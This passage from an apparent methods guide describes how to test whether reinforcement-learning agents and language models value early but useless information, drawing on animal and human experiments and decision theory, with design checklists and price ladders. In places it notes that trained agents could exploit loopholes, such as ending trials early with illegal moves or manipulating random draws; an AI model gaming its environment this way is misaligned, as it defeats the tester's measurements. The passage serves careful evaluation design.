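Animals may face this situation when they hunt. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) considers a predator that searches for a time s, chases for a time t and catches its prey with probability p, then handles it for a time h. If the predator finishes every chase, its rate of return is p/(s + t + ph). If it learns at the start which chases are hopeless and drops them, the rate rises to p/(s + p(t + h)). The paper suggests that animals ignore search time when they compare two kinds of prey, in which case p cancels out and the rate becomes 1/(t +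 h). The informative prey then looks better than any uninformative prey that sometimes escapes, however rarely the predator catches the informative one.

Vasconcelos and Kacelnik's team tested starlings in a task the birds could not quit. Both options ended ten seconds after the choice. The informative option gave food 20 per cent of the time and showed the birds at once whether food was coming, while the other gave food 50 per cent of the time and no useful signal. By the last three sessions, the starlings chose the informative option on 99.9 per cent of trials. They still preferred it when the experimenters reduced its chance of food to 10 per cent, which meant losing 80 per cent of the food they could have had. The team explains this preference as the result of a rule that suits hunting in the wild but fails in the laboratory.

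An agent trained in an environment with an exit could acquire the same habit and keep it after the tester blocks the exit. The tester can often control a reinforcement-learning agent's training, and should block the exit there too.

It is easy to overlook ways an agent can end a trial early. An agent may be able to end an episode by making an illegal move, and a language model may be able to end a conversation by giving its final answer early. Every trial should therefore last ten steps whatever the agent does. The experiment should also have a fixed number of trials, because a fixed total running time rewards anything that shortens a trial.

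### Planning and saving

Early news is also useful to anyone who can move resources between dates, so Meissner and Pfeiffer used YouTube time instead of money as the uncertain reward. They distinguish uncertainty about income, which a person can plan around, from uncertainty about consumption, which leaves nothing to adjust once the person learns the outcome. They argue that experiments that pay money on different dates can show whether people anticipate the planning advantage, but not whether they prefer earlier or later news for its own sake.

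The planning advantage of early information can be large enough to be mistaken for a preference for learning early. Suppose a person has 10 points to spend over two periods and will receive either 20 more or nothing in the second, with equal chance. She can save but not borrow, and her utility is the sum of the square roots of what she spends in each period. If she learns the outcome now, she spends all 10 points now after good news and 5 after bad news, for an expected utility of 6.05. If she learns it later, her best choice is to spend about 6.8 points now and save the rest, for an expected utility of 5.91. She would give up about 4.7 per cent of all her points to know early. That is close to the 4.52 per cent that Meissner and Pfeiffer measured for consumption, even though she values early information only for planning.

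A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is usually like consumption, since it counts when it arrives and the agent can't store it. It becomes income if the environment has a currency, an inventory or a shop. The same applies to a language model if its points buy extra attempts or tool calls later. The points in a timing test should therefore count toward the score and have no other use.

### Saving effort

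If an agent has to work for its prize, learning early that it has lost lets it stop working. Suppose it must press a button at every step to stay eligible, and each press deducts 0.2 points. An agent that sees a losing result at step one can skip the remaining nine presses and avoid losing 1.8 points. Half of the results are losses, so early news is worth 0.9 points on average, or 9 per cent of the lottery's average prize. The agent in the previous section that lost 0.1 points for each uncertain step had the same premium.

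Meissner and Pfeiffer prevented participants from saving effort or time. Everyone spent 90 minutes in the laboratory at each of the two later sessions, and each session was divided into 180 units of 30 seconds. A unit of the dull task lasted its full 30 seconds even if the participant finished it sooner. Participants earned €5 for each session and a €35 bonus for completing the assigned work, whichever option they had chosen.

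Learning the result early can save a language model tokens, because it can plan for one outcome instead of writing out plans for both a win and a loss. If the experiment deducts 0.01 points per token and early news saves 60 tokens, the early option gives the agent an extra 0.6 points. A limit on the total length of the conversation has a similar effect, even without an explicit deduction. Reading the early message also uses tokens, which can bias the agent against the early option. The tester can prevent both biases by not deducting points for tokens, leaving ample room in the conversation and sending a message of the same length at every step under both options.

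### Learning for later rounds

Information that is useless in one trial may be useful in the next. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) note in *To know or not to know?*, a review of experiments on curiosity in animals, that people can remember information that has no immediate use and recall it later. In a timing test, an agent could most obviously learn the lottery's odds from a result.

Suppose the chance of winning is either 25 or 75 per cent for the whole session, and the agent begins by thinking both equally likely. In the next round it can take the lottery again or accept 10 points for sure. Without any results, the lottery is also worth 10 points, so the choice makes no difference. After one win, the chance of winning again is 62.5 per cent and the lottery is worth 12.5 points. After one loss, the lottery is worth 7.5 points, so the agent should take the sure 10. Choosing the better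 option in each case gives an average of 11.25 points, so seeing a single result is worth 1.25 points in the next round alone.

Seeing a result early helps with later rounds only if it arrives in time for a decision that the late option misses. When each round starts after the previous one has ended, an agent that waits until step ten still learns its result before it chooses again. The early option has an advantage if rounds overlap, or if the late option never shows individual results and only adds the points to a final total. The simplest design tells the agent the odds, keeps them constant, draws each result independently and finishes one round before starting the next. Clearing the agent's memory between trials adds protection but also prevents the agent from learning how the experiment works, so it suits the test phase better than training.

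Some programs draw the random result only when they are about to display it, and the actions an agent takes in the meantime can change which random number comes next. An agent trained for millions of steps might learn to exploit this. Drawing and storing the result before the agent chooses prevents this.

### Checking the design by calculation

A tester can calculate V(S) for the finished experiment instead of relying on a list of known leaks. The calculation depends only on the task, so it works equally well for a language model whose inner workings nobody can analyse. The basic trial has few states, so the tester can use a standard method, which is to start at the last step, find the best action in each state, and work backwards. The tester does this once with the agent forced to take the early option and once with the late option. If the best expected rewards differ, the news has a use,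 and the best policy for the early option shows what that use is.

The calculation should cover the whole session. In the example with the exit, the best policy averages 10 points per trial under either option, so analyzing a single trial would not reveal the problem. The difference between 1.0 and 1.82 points per step appears only when the calculation includes the trials the agent can start after quitting.

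It is also worth repeating the calculation for an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total points, or some other curved function of them. Such an agent doesn't care about timing for its own sake, so any difference in value between learning early and learning late must come from a use for the information. This check would have exposed the problem with the gamble at step five.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, use this kind of calculation on a larger scale. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, consists of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff, in which a human or simulated operator knows facts that the agent lacks. For each missing fact, an optimisation program calculates a *regret*:

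Δ = min_x max{loss of plan x if the fact holds, loss of plan x if it does not}

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The regret is therefore zero exactly when one plan is best in both cases, which is also the condition for equality in Good's theorem. Although regret measures the worst case and V(S) measures an average, a fact that is worthless by one measure is also worthless by the other, as long as both cases have some chance of being true.

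In one task, the agent plans a candy blend, and the best possible profit is $2,800. An agent that had not learned the current price of glucose syrup would expect $3,250, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the regret from not knowing it is zero. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret from not knowing it is 0.093. Like the glucose price, the result of a lottery should change how much the agent can expect to earn but not what it should do.

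The calculation should include every message that the agent will receive, because a signal that is useless alone can become useful when combined with other information. In another task, a 25-minute limit on passenger journeys has a regret of zero if the agent knows only the existing records, but 0.141 once it knows all the other missing facts. Similarly, a lottery result might be useless until a message at step three offers to buy the agent's claim.

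Tang and colleagues also paired useful facts with similar-sounding ones that don't affect the best plan. The models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the useful facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the useless ones. So even when a calculation proves that information is useless, a language model may not treat it as useless. That separate problem needs its own controls.

### Checking the design with a diagram

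When an environment is too large to solve exactly, a *causal influence diagram* can help. It represents a decision problem with nodes for chance events, decisions and rewards, and arrows for what affects what. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for problems with one decision. In a causal diagram of the problem, the tester draws an arrow from the signal to the decision, then looks for an open path from the signal to any reward the decision can affect, holding fixed the decision and everything else the agent observes. A path is closed if a variable in the middle of a chain of causes, or a common cause, is fixed. It is also closed if two of its arrows meet at a variable, unless that variable or one of its effects is fixed. If every path is closed, the signal is worthless whatever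 numbers the tester attaches to the diagram.

In their example, a university predicts a student's grade. Their diagram assumes that the student's school affects the grade but gender does not, so only the school could be worth knowing.

Suppose the agent in the basic trial solves a puzzle during the wait. The lottery result has an arrow to the lottery payment, and the agent's move has an arrow to the puzzle score. The only path from the result to the puzzle score runs through the move, which is fixed, so the result is worthless. If the agent could sell its claim, the decision to sell and the lottery result would both have arrows to the same payment, so the path would be open and the result could have value.

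Everitt and colleagues prove that when a path is open, some set of numbers would make the signal useful, but the tester's own numbers may not. An open path is therefore a reason to solve the problem exactly or, better, to redesign the trial. A closed path shows that the signal is useless only if the diagram includes every relevant arrow, and a tester who forgot that the agent could quit would leave one out. These diagrams also add up the rewards from separate nodes, so if the agent is risk averse about its total, the lottery and the puzzle need to feed into a single reward node, which opens the path from the result.

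Most trials involve several decisions, and van Merwijk and colleagues prove that a repeated version of the test works in such cases. The tester removes arrows that carry no useful information one at a time, because removing one can make another useless. Suppose the agent can see the lottery result at both step two and step five, and its puzzle score depends on its moves at both steps. The result doesn't help the agent choose its move at step five, so the tester removes the arrow into that step. Knowing the result at step two could have been useful only because the result might influence the later move, so the tester can now remove that arrow too.

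The order of removal doesn't matter. The proof requires that the agent can choose well at each step without knowing what policy it followed earlier. This is always true if the agent remembers its past observations and actions, but may not be if its memory is limited.

### When an agent is better off not knowing

Every leak so far has made early news attractive, but an agent may also have a practical reason to avoid free information. Good's theorem rules this out only if the agent is certain it will react to the information correctly, and Neth argues that even a rational agent should often doubt this. Neth gives the example of a grader who prefers not to know a student's name, in case the student's earlier good mark influences the grade too much.

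In one example, Ann can bet on heads or tails for the second of two fair coin flips, or decline to bet. She wins $1 if she is right and loses $2 if she is wrong. She knows that the flips are independent, but she thinks there is a small probability ε that after seeing the first one she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 per cent confident that the second will come up the other way. She would then bet, and by her current beliefs that bet loses 50 cents on average. Seeing the first flip is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her. If ε is 0.2, she should pay up to 10 cents not to see it.

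A trained agent doesn't need beliefs about its own mistakes to behave like this. If it played worse during the wait whenever it saw a losing cue, it earned less after choosing the early option, so training pushed it towards the late one. A tester could easily mistake the result for a preference for learning outcomes late.

An agent may also avoid information because its preferences violate expected utility. Neth cites a 1988 proof by the economist Peter Wakker that agents whose preferences break the independence axiom, a core assumption of expected utility, will reject free information in some situations. One example is the disappointment-averse agent from the previous section, which values a chance p of winning X points, and otherwise nothing, at pX/(2 − p). Here it judges each plan by its overall odds, so it doesn't care when the news arrives or in how many pieces.

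Suppose this agent has a ticket with a 50 per cent chance of being valid. At step five, it must choose whether a valid ticket gives 14 points for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 20 points.

- If it doesn't know whether the ticket is valid, the certain payment amounts to a 50 per cent chance of 14 points, which it values at 4.67. The risky payment amounts to a 40 per cent chance of 20 points, which it values at 5. It chooses the risky payment.
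- If it already knows that the ticket is valid, the certain payment is worth 14 and the risky one 13.33. It chooses the certain payment.

Before it learns anything, the agent prefers the first plan, but it can foresee that early news would lead it to follow the second. It would give up nearly 7 per cent of its points to stay uninformed until it has chosen. An agent that maximises expected points would always choose the risky payment, so if we calculated the value of the news only for that agent, we would conclude that it had no value.

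Removing the decision at step five solves this problem. Ann has no reason to fear the first coin flip if she can't bet on the second, and the disappointment-averse agent can't abandon a plan if it has nothing to choose. The single-action design removes reasons to avoid early news that come from later decisions, as well as reasons to seek it.

### A checklist for the finished trial

1. **Draw.** Store the result before the agent chooses. Run the trial twice from the same random seed, once with each option, and confirm that the result is identical.
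2. **Actions.** Replace the agent's actions after the choice with random ones. The reward at every step should stay the same.
3. **Length.** Try to end a trial early by every available means, including illegal moves and premature answers. It should still last ten steps.
4. **Payment.** Pay at the same step under both options, in points that the agent cannot spend, save, trade or exchange for further attempts.
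5. **Effort.** Require the same number of actions under both options, send messages of equal length and do not charge for computation.
6. **Later rounds.** State the odds, draw each result independently, show the result by step ten under both options and never let rounds overlap.
7. **Training.** Where the tester controls the agent's training, check that early news was useless there too. Otherwise, record what uses it had.
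8. **Calculation.** Find the best expected reward for the whole session under each option, then repeat the exercise for a risk-averse agent and for one that violates expected utility. All the differences should be zero when the agent has nothing to decide.
9. **Known answer.** Run the calculation again for the positive control, in which the agent can sell its claim for 8 points. If early news doesn't come out at 4 points per trial, the calculation itself has an error.

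## Pricing early information: designs from experiments with people and animals

An agent that values only reward should refuse to give up any of it for useless information. To test this, a tester has to see what the agent chooses when the early option yields less reward, and also when the late option does. Experiments with people and animals offer several ways to do this. Some suit trained agents with almost no changes, but others could lead a tester to see a preference that isn't there or miss one that is.

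### Why both options need a price

When the early and late options give the same reward, even an indifferent agent may choose the early one every time. Reducing the reward for the early option helps distinguish this habit from a preference, because an indifferent agent should stop choosing it once it loses enough reward by doing so.

Most experiments charge only for the early option, so they can miss some preferences. The table shows what five agents choose when one option pays less than the other. The lottery pays 20 points or nothing, so a 5 per cent cut reduces the prize to 19.

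| Agent | Late pays 15% less | Late pays 5% less | Equal pay | Early pays 5% less | Early pays 15% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only counts reward | Early | Early | Either | Late | Late |
| Would give up 10% to learn early | Early | Early | Early | Early | Late |
| Would give up 10% to learn late | Early | Late | Late | Late | Late |
| Ignores prices, takes the early option | Early | Early | Early | Early | Early |
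| Picks at random | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either |

A tester who reduced the reward only for the early option would see only the last three columns. In those columns, an agent that would give up reward to learn late makes the same choices as an agent that considers only reward and happens to pick the late option when the rewards are equal.

An agent that ignores differences in payoff could look like one with a very large timing premium. To tell them apart, the test can include an early option with a payoff so low that no plausible preference would justify choosing it. If an agent still takes the early option when its payoff is 90 per cent lower, it has probably not understood the payoffs.

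Charging for both options also helps distinguish a timing preference from random mistakes. Suppose an agent has no timing preference but chooses noisily, according to the formula from the first section, with a temperature of 0.5 points. When the early option costs 0.5 points more, the agent still chooses it 27 per cent of the time. A tester who ran only these trials might conclude that the agent sometimes pays for early news. But the agent also chooses the late option 27 per cent of the time when the late option costs 0.5 points more, and noise of this kind cannot make the two rates differ. If early news were worth 0.25 points to the agent, the rates would be 38 and 18 per cent.

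### Charging only the winners

The experiment by Bennett and colleagues is the best starting point for a price ladder. Participants had two seconds to choose between the informative set of five cards, where a black majority meant a win of 20 cents, and the random set. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, and the experimenters deducted this price only from a win. Since half of the lotteries won, the average cost was half of the stated price:

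| Stated price | Payment after a win | Average cost | Share of average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 20 cents | 0 cents | 0% |
| 1 cent | 19 cents | 0.5 cents | 5% |
| 3 cents | 17 cents | 1.5 cents | 15% |
| 5 cents | 15 cents | 2.5 cents | 25% |

Nobody could lose money under this scheme, so loss aversion could not affect the choice. At any price above zero, the informative set pays less after a win and the same after a loss, so anyone who prefers more money to less, including a reward-counting agent, should refuse it whatever their attitude to risk.

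Participants chose the informative set on 44 per cent of trials, and less often as the price rose. The 2.87 per cent of winnings that they gave up overall does not measure a timing premium, because it depends on which prices the experimenters picked. A participant who bought at every price would have given up only 11.25 per cent, the average of the last column. Someone with a true premium of 10 per cent would buy at 0 and 1 cents and refuse at 3 and 5, so she would choose the informative set half the time and give up 1.25 per cent of her winnings. Her choices would show only that her premium was between 5 and 15 per cent, because the experiment offered no price in between.

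Participants sometimes bought the information at each of the three positive prices. Stray key presses could explain some of these purchases, so the comparison of two models is more convincing. Both models allowed for noisy choices and mistaken key presses. The first based the value of each option only on money, and the second also included a penalty for uncertainty. The second model fitted 37 of the 40 participants better, and it still fitted the group better when Bennett and colleagues left out the trials in which the information was free.

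Their penalty depends on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If p is the chance of winning, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 at even odds and 0 when the outcome is certain. The model multiplies the value of each state the participant might enter next by e^(−kH), where k measures the participant's aversion to uncertainty. In the basic trial, the late option has nine uncertain steps, so with k = 0.01 it is worth 10 × e^(−0.09), or about 9.14 points. The timing premium is 8.6 per cent.

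This penalty multiplies the value of the lottery, so it grows with the stakes, unlike the fixed deduction of 0.1 points per step in an earlier section. If a tester doubles every reward, an agent with this penalty therefore offers the same share as before, as an Epstein-Zin agent does. The formula gives the wrong preference for losses. If a lottery takes away 10 points on average, the penalty shrinks the loss to 9.14, so an agent meant to dislike uncertainty prefers to learn the outcome late. A tester who wants to include losses should subtract the penalty instead of multiplying by it.

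Bennett and colleagues add that a bonus for information can predict the same choices as a penalty for uncertainty. Choice data alone may therefore not show which of the two explains the behavior.

### Cues that look alike

The uninformative cards matter as much to this design as the prices, because they give people who decline the information something to watch too. Bennett and colleagues also varied which set of cards was informative and which key selected it, and neither made a significant difference.

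People may still pay less attention to cards that they know are meaningless, which could make that option seem less rewarding. To keep participants watching, the experimenters replaced a card with a white X on about 10 per cent of trials. Participants lost $1 if they failed to respond to the X by pressing a key within 1.5 seconds. Participants responded about equally well whichever set of cards they were watching.

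The cards reveal the outcome gradually, which is a drawback when testing early against late news. If the first card is black, the chance of winning rises from 50 to about 69 per cent, and the first three cards settle the outcome in only a quarter of trials. Someone who enjoys suspense might pay to see the cards even if she didn't care when a single signal arrived. A tester should therefore run a version with one informative cue at step one and one uninformative cue that looks the same.

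In a second experiment, each card took 1, 3 or 5 seconds, so the whole wait lasted 6, 18 or 30 seconds. If people disliked every uncertain second equally, they should have chosen the informative set most often when the cards were slowest, because it then saved them the most uncertain time. Instead, they chose it slightly less often when the cards were slower. Bennett and colleagues suggest that people discount future information in the same way as future money. But slower cards both delayed the news and lengthened the wait, so it is hard to say which mattered. With a trained agent, the tester can separate the two by first moving only the cue within a ten-step wait, then keeping the cue at step one and changing only the length of the wait.

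### What to charge, and when

In the lottery above, taking 1 cent from a win is the same as reducing every payment by 5 per cent, because a loss pays nothing. The two differ when the agent also receives other rewards, which the test must include to detect Epstein-Zin preferences.

The agent in the three-date example receives 4 points, then 4 more, then either 1 or 9. It would give up 7.6 per cent of all its rewards to learn the result early. If the tester instead takes points only after a win, the agent would accept a cut in the winning reward from 9 points to about 3.4. It would then lose 2.8 points on average, nearly 22 per cent of its expected total of 13. The percentage is higher even though the agent's preferences are the same, because the agent is so risk averse that it cares mainly about the losing outcome and readily gives up points it would receive only after winning.

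The timing premium is a share of reward, so the tester should reduce every reward by the same percentage. The reduction then also takes effect when the reward arrives, rather than when the agent chooses. Suppose the agent in the basic trial has a discount factor of 0.95, which makes the lottery worth about 6 points when it chooses. A fee of 1 point at that moment is about 17 per cent of the lottery's value, while the same fee at step ten is only 10 per cent. Taking the fee at the moment of choice would therefore make an impatient agent seem less interested in early news.

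### Prices that the subject has to discover

*The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that animals have to learn the payoffs by trying the options, and that it is unclear whether they know they are giving up food for information. In the experiments it cites, pigeons made the same choice as the starlings in the previous section, preferring an informative option with a 20 per cent chance of food to an uninformative one with a 50 per cent chance.

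Lowering the odds of winning is an awkward way to make an agent give up reward for early information, because it changes the uncertainty as well as the average reward. A 20 per cent chance of winning has an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50 per cent chance, and four out of five of its signals are bad news. Some Kreps-Porteus agents prefer early news at one chance of winning and late news at another, so lowering the odds could itself change the preference. Reducing the prize avoids this problem because the odds stay the same.

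Embrey and colleagues had participants learn the size of the prizes for themselves, to bring experiments with people closer to those with animals. Forty-seven people chose between "Find Out Now" and "Keep It Secret" 60 times. Both options gave a 50% chance of winning a prize, which arrived after 20 seconds. Participants who chose "Find Out Now" immediately saw a happy face if they had won or a sad face if they had lost. Those who chose "Keep It Secret" saw a confused face in either case. Wins were worth 70 to 90 points under "Find Out Now" and 110 to 130 under "Keep It Secret", so the options averaged 40 and 60 points per choice.

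Participants knew the odds and what the faces meant, but not the payoffs. The price of early information was a third of their average reward. A participant who remembered one win from each option could work out which paid more.

A control group of 52 people chose between a square and a triangle. The payoffs were the same as in the experimental group, but neither shape gave early news. People who are still learning often pick the poorer option, so without this comparison the experimenters could have mistaken such errors for a willingness to accept a lower payoff for early news. The odds of choosing the poorer option were 1.76 times as high when it was informative (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 2.98). An odds ratio of 1.76 would raise a control-group rate of 30 per cent, for example, to 43 per cent.

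The second experiment, with 253 students, had more mixed results. The odds ratio was 1.46 when the informative option paid less and 1.32 when both options paid the same, though the second figure was only just significant. When the informative option paid more, the ratio was 1.01, or no difference. A consistent preference for early information should have had some effect there too, and Embrey and colleagues describe the result as surprising.

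The experimenters also asked participants to estimate the payoffs, because the pleasure of good news might lead people to overestimate the early option's prizes and choose it for that reason. The estimates were noisy and showed no consistent sign of this. A trained agent's payoff estimates are worth checking too, since an agent that has learned the wrong payoffs may give up reward by mistake rather than in exchange for early information.

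### The same news, described differently

Even a well-priced choice can give opposite results depending on its wording. Nielsen's participants preferred later news when the choice was presented as a two-stage lottery, but earlier news when it was presented as a source of information. Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter (2024), in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, explain that chance events were still to happen in the lottery version, while the outcome was already fixed in the other.

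For the basic trial, the two wordings could be:

- "The computer will draw the result at step one or at step ten. Which do you prefer?"
- "The computer has already drawn the result. Would you like to see it at step one or at step ten?"

The previous section recommended storing the result before the agent chooses, so the standard trial matches the second wording, under which people preferred early news. A language model trained on human text might follow the same pattern. To use the first wording truthfully, the tester must actually draw the result at the chosen step, from a random source that the agent cannot influence.

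A reinforcement-learning agent that receives no verbal instructions cannot respond to this difference, because it observes the same signals with the same probabilities whether the program draws the result at the start or just before showing it. Testing both wordings is therefore useful only for agents that read a description of the task.

People's choices can also depend on whether a lottery is over prizes or over chances of winning. Lee and colleagues showed people three cards and let them choose whether the computer would remove two of them at once, which settled the result immediately, or one after the other. In one version the cards carried prizes of 40, 60 and 80 credits, and in the other they carried chances of 40, 60 and 80 per cent of winning 100 credits. The average payment was 60 credits in both versions. Under the Kreps-Porteus model, people have no reason to choose differently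 between the two. Yet most people had the cards removed one at a time when they carried prizes and both at once when they carried chances. The correlation between a person's choices in the two versions was only 0.17.

Lee and colleagues think that people compare the lotteries they might face after each card disappears, and that they resolve uncertainty gradually in the hope of reaching a better one. In their experiment, people who learned that the best card was gone tended to switch to finishing at once. Removing both cards together gave people the result all at once but also sooner, so the experiment can't show which of these they wanted. A tester could isolate timing by comparing a single signal at step one with a single signal at step ten.

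### Paying to feel sure

Some people pay for information only when they are about to make a decision. In *Paying For Confidence*, participants guessed which of two boxes contained $20. A computer picked one of two urns at random, then drew a ball from it to decide where the money went. In one version, the money always went in box A if the computer picked the first urn, and went there 60 per cent of the time if it picked the second. Participants could pay to learn which urn it had picked, although box A was the better choice either way.

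The lowest fee, 50 cents, was about 3 per cent of the $16 that choosing box A was worth on average. Eighteen of 23 participants agreed to pay it, and eight agreed to pay $4, a quarter of the average payment. In a second group, the experimenters first asked people which box they would choose for each urn, and 11 of 21 still paid 50 cents. In a third group, people could buy the information only after choosing a box, and just one of 21 did.

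The third group provides only weak evidence that people don't value early news for its own sake. These participants received their payment immediately after the experiment's choices, so the news could have reached them only slightly early. Learning that the computer had picked the second urn would also have left them uncertain about the money. Bennett and colleagues' participants, by contrast, faced an 18-second wait and could see cards that settled the outcome completely. Many of them paid even though they had no decision to feel confident about. In a small follow-up to the box experiment, a longer delay increased the share of buyers, but only at the 13 per cent significance level.

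The difference between the second and third groups suggests a useful test for a trained agent. The tester can let the agent choose between two lotteries, one of which is plainly better, and offer the same useless news before the choice in some trials and after it in others. Many agents have learned to gather information before they act, and an agent with this habit should buy the news mainly before choosing. An agent that dislikes waiting in uncertainty should also buy it after choosing, if the wait is long enough.

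Another 24 people received the same 50-cent offer 20 times. Half never bought the information. The others made 40 purchases in the first five rounds and 34 in the last five, with no significant decline over the session. The buyers therefore didn't learn to stop as the offer was repeated, and a group average would have described neither them nor the refusers well.

### Effort and pain as prices

In experiments with people, charging even a small amount of money can sharply reduce interest in information. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* (Goh, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) used physical effort instead. Its 26 participants played a lottery with nine cards that paid 10 cents if most were the winning colour. They saw some of the cards at the start and could reveal the rest early by squeezing a handle. The required force ranged from 13 to 78 per cent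 of each person's maximum. Those who declined still had to squeeze at 13 per cent and learned the outcome only at the end, so the choice was between early and late news.

Requiring effort for early information shows how much a subject values it only if the tester knows how much the subject dislikes the effort. Goh and colleagues measured this in a separate task, where the same people squeezed the handle for money. In the best model, an option's value to the average participant fell by 7.75 × E² cents, where E is the share of maximum force. The hardest squeeze was therefore equivalent to losing about 4.7 cents, nearly the average payment of a fair lottery. It also carried a risk, because anyone who failed to reach the required force lost the lottery.

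People revealed the cards less often as the effort increased, and most often when the outcome was very uncertain. They were also more interested when they were likely to win. A 90 per cent chance and a 10 per cent chance are equally uncertain, so an aversion to uncertainty alone predicts no difference between them. The squared anticipation bonus from an earlier section also predicts no difference, because its gain from early news is proportional to p(1 − p), which is the same for both. Goh and colleagues had to add a separate term for good news. A tester who uses only even odds would miss this kind of preference.

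For a trained agent, extra steps or a tedious task could replace the handle, but the tester would again need a separate experiment to convert that work into points. Deducting reward needs no conversion, so it is the better default. Work is mainly useful for checking whether the agent will also give up things other than reward for early information.

In *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023), forty participants saw two possible prizes for a coin flip but did not know which side of the coin paid which. They could find out by accepting low, moderate or high pain from a heated probe on the forearm. Higher pain deterred more of them, but they still accepted high pain in nearly half of the trials. Refusing did not shorten the trial, so saving time was not a reason to refuse.

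However, participants who refused never learned how much they had won on that trial, although the experimenters added the winnings to their total. The experiment therefore compares learning the result with never learning it, and provides little evidence about whether participants prefer to learn it earlier. An agent might give up a lot to learn a result it would otherwise never see, but would give up nothing to see it at step one instead of step ten.

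Bode and colleagues also varied the average prize and the gap between the two prizes independently. People accepted pain more often when either was larger. A penalty based on the variance of the prize could explain the effect of the gap, but one that depends only on the odds cannot, because every fair coin flip has the same entropy. Testers can copy this part of the design by comparing a lottery for 9 or 11 points with one for 1 or 19, which has the same odds and the same average of 10 points but a larger gap.

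### What changes for a trained agent

Time and patience limit how many prices an experimenter can test on people. Bennett and colleagues used four, over 112 trials that took about an hour. With a trained agent, the tester can use much finer price steps, in two passes. The first pass might cut one option and then the other by 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 90 per cent. If the agent switches between 3 and 10 per cent, a second pass in steps of 1 per cent locates the switching point more closely. Noisy agents will not switch at one clear point, so estimating their premium requires statistical methods, which a later section covers.

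The prices should be presented in random order, as they were for the human participants. Otherwise, an agent that remembers earlier trials might keep repeating its last choice as the price rises, which would make its premium look larger than it is.

The control group can also be better matched than any human one. Embrey and colleagues had to compare different people, but a tester can start two reinforcement-learning agents from identical networks and train them on the same payoffs, with cues that predict the outcome for one agent but not the other. The tester needs several such pairs, because chance events in training can still make two agents behave differently. A language model can be given both versions of the task in fresh conversations.

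A language model can read the price in the prompt. A reinforcement-learning agent can receive it as a number in its observations, but must learn from experience how that number affects its reward. If the price affects the reward only when the agent wins, half the trials in a fair lottery teach it nothing about the price. An agent that seems willing to pay for early information may therefore just need more training. To check, the tester can offer two options that both reveal the outcome late but differ in price. An agent that has learned what the prices mean should choose the cheaper one.

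For a language model, the tester can also adapt the questions that the second group answered in *Paying For Confidence*. Before choosing, the model states how many points it will receive under each option after a win and after a loss. If it answers wrongly, its choice may rest on a misunderstanding. The questions could influence the choice, so some trials should leave them out.

Finally, the box experiment played out only one of each person's 15 decisions, chosen at random, which kept the cost down and still gave people a reason to take each decision seriously. With artificial agents, it is usually practical to play out every trial in full. The agent then receives the news it chose and loses the reward it agreed to give up, and the tester doesn't have to assume that the agent understands the random selection.

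## Testing reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is the easiest kind of learned agent to test, because the tester writes its reward, controls its training and can often read its value estimates. Several ordinary features of learning can make such an agent choose the early option every time, even if its reward includes nothing for information, and sometimes even when choosing early reduces its reward.

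### Building the trial

The basic trial needs only a small program. At step zero the agent chooses an option. Under the early option, the screen shows one of two signals from step one, one meaning a win and the other a loss. Under the late option, it shows one of two other signals, picked at random, and the result appears only with the payment at step ten. Every screen also shows the step number, the chosen option and the price of each option. At any one price there are only about forty screens, so the agent can keep its value estimates in a table instead of a neural network.

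The four signals follow an experiment with monkeys that *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in 'Observing Behavior'* (Beierholm and Dayan, 2010) set out to explain. The monkeys had an even chance of a large or a tiny drink of water. On some trials they could choose only the informative target, on others only the uninformative one, and on the rest they chose freely between the two. In the paper's simulations, 160 of the 480 trials in a session were free choices.

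A trained agent needs the forced trials too. If it always chose freely, a few early losses under one option could make it permanently stop choosing that option, and it would never get the results that would correct its estimate.

A simple agent learns from its *prediction error*:

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Here V̂(s) is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from screen s, r is the reward it has just received and s′ is the next screen. The agent changes V̂(s) by δ multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate. Since the trial lasts only ten steps, the tester can set γ to 1, so that the agent values later rewards as much as immediate ones.

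Before testing for a preference, the tester should confirm that the agent can't profit from the signals. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates the value of information by comparing an agent that has it with one that doesn't. For the basic trial, the tester can train a second agent with the signals blanked out. Both agents should average 10 points. If the agents can also sell the claim, the one that sees the signals should average 14, as calculated earlier.

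### Training, freezing and testing

What the test can show depends on how the agent was trained. If the agent trains on the test trial, it loses reward whenever it chooses to learn the outcome early, so an agent that learns only from reward should eventually stop choosing this. If it still does so after long training, something in its learning algorithm is probably responsible. If the agent trains on other tasks and only afterwards encounters a trial where early knowledge is useless, its choices show what it has carried over from those tasks. In that case, the tester can teach it what the reward deductions mean by using the pairs of late options from the previous section, which deduct different amounts.

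After training, the tester freezes the agent's weights so that they no longer update. Otherwise, the agent's choices late in the test would partly reflect what it learned earlier in the test. The tester also switches off random exploration and any bonus used in training. Freezing the weights does not clear the memory of a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so the tester has to reset that memory before each trial.

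The frozen agent then goes through the price ladder on both sides. The price can affect how often an agent looks even when the information is useful. In *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021), agents learned to balance a pole on a cart and chose when to measure its state. An agent that lost 0.3 points per measurement learned to measure only when it needed to, unlike one that measured for free. So frequent looking at a price of zero is weak evidence that an agent values what it sees.

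The whole procedure needs repeating with many random seeds, because a small error in a reward maximiser's estimates can determine every choice it makes when neither option carries a penalty. The seeds are the numbers that fix the network's starting weights and the chance events in training. Among 50 such agents trained from different seeds, about 25 should favour each option. If the errors are around 0.03 points, a penalty of 1 per cent, or 0.1 points, on one option should make all of them choose the other.

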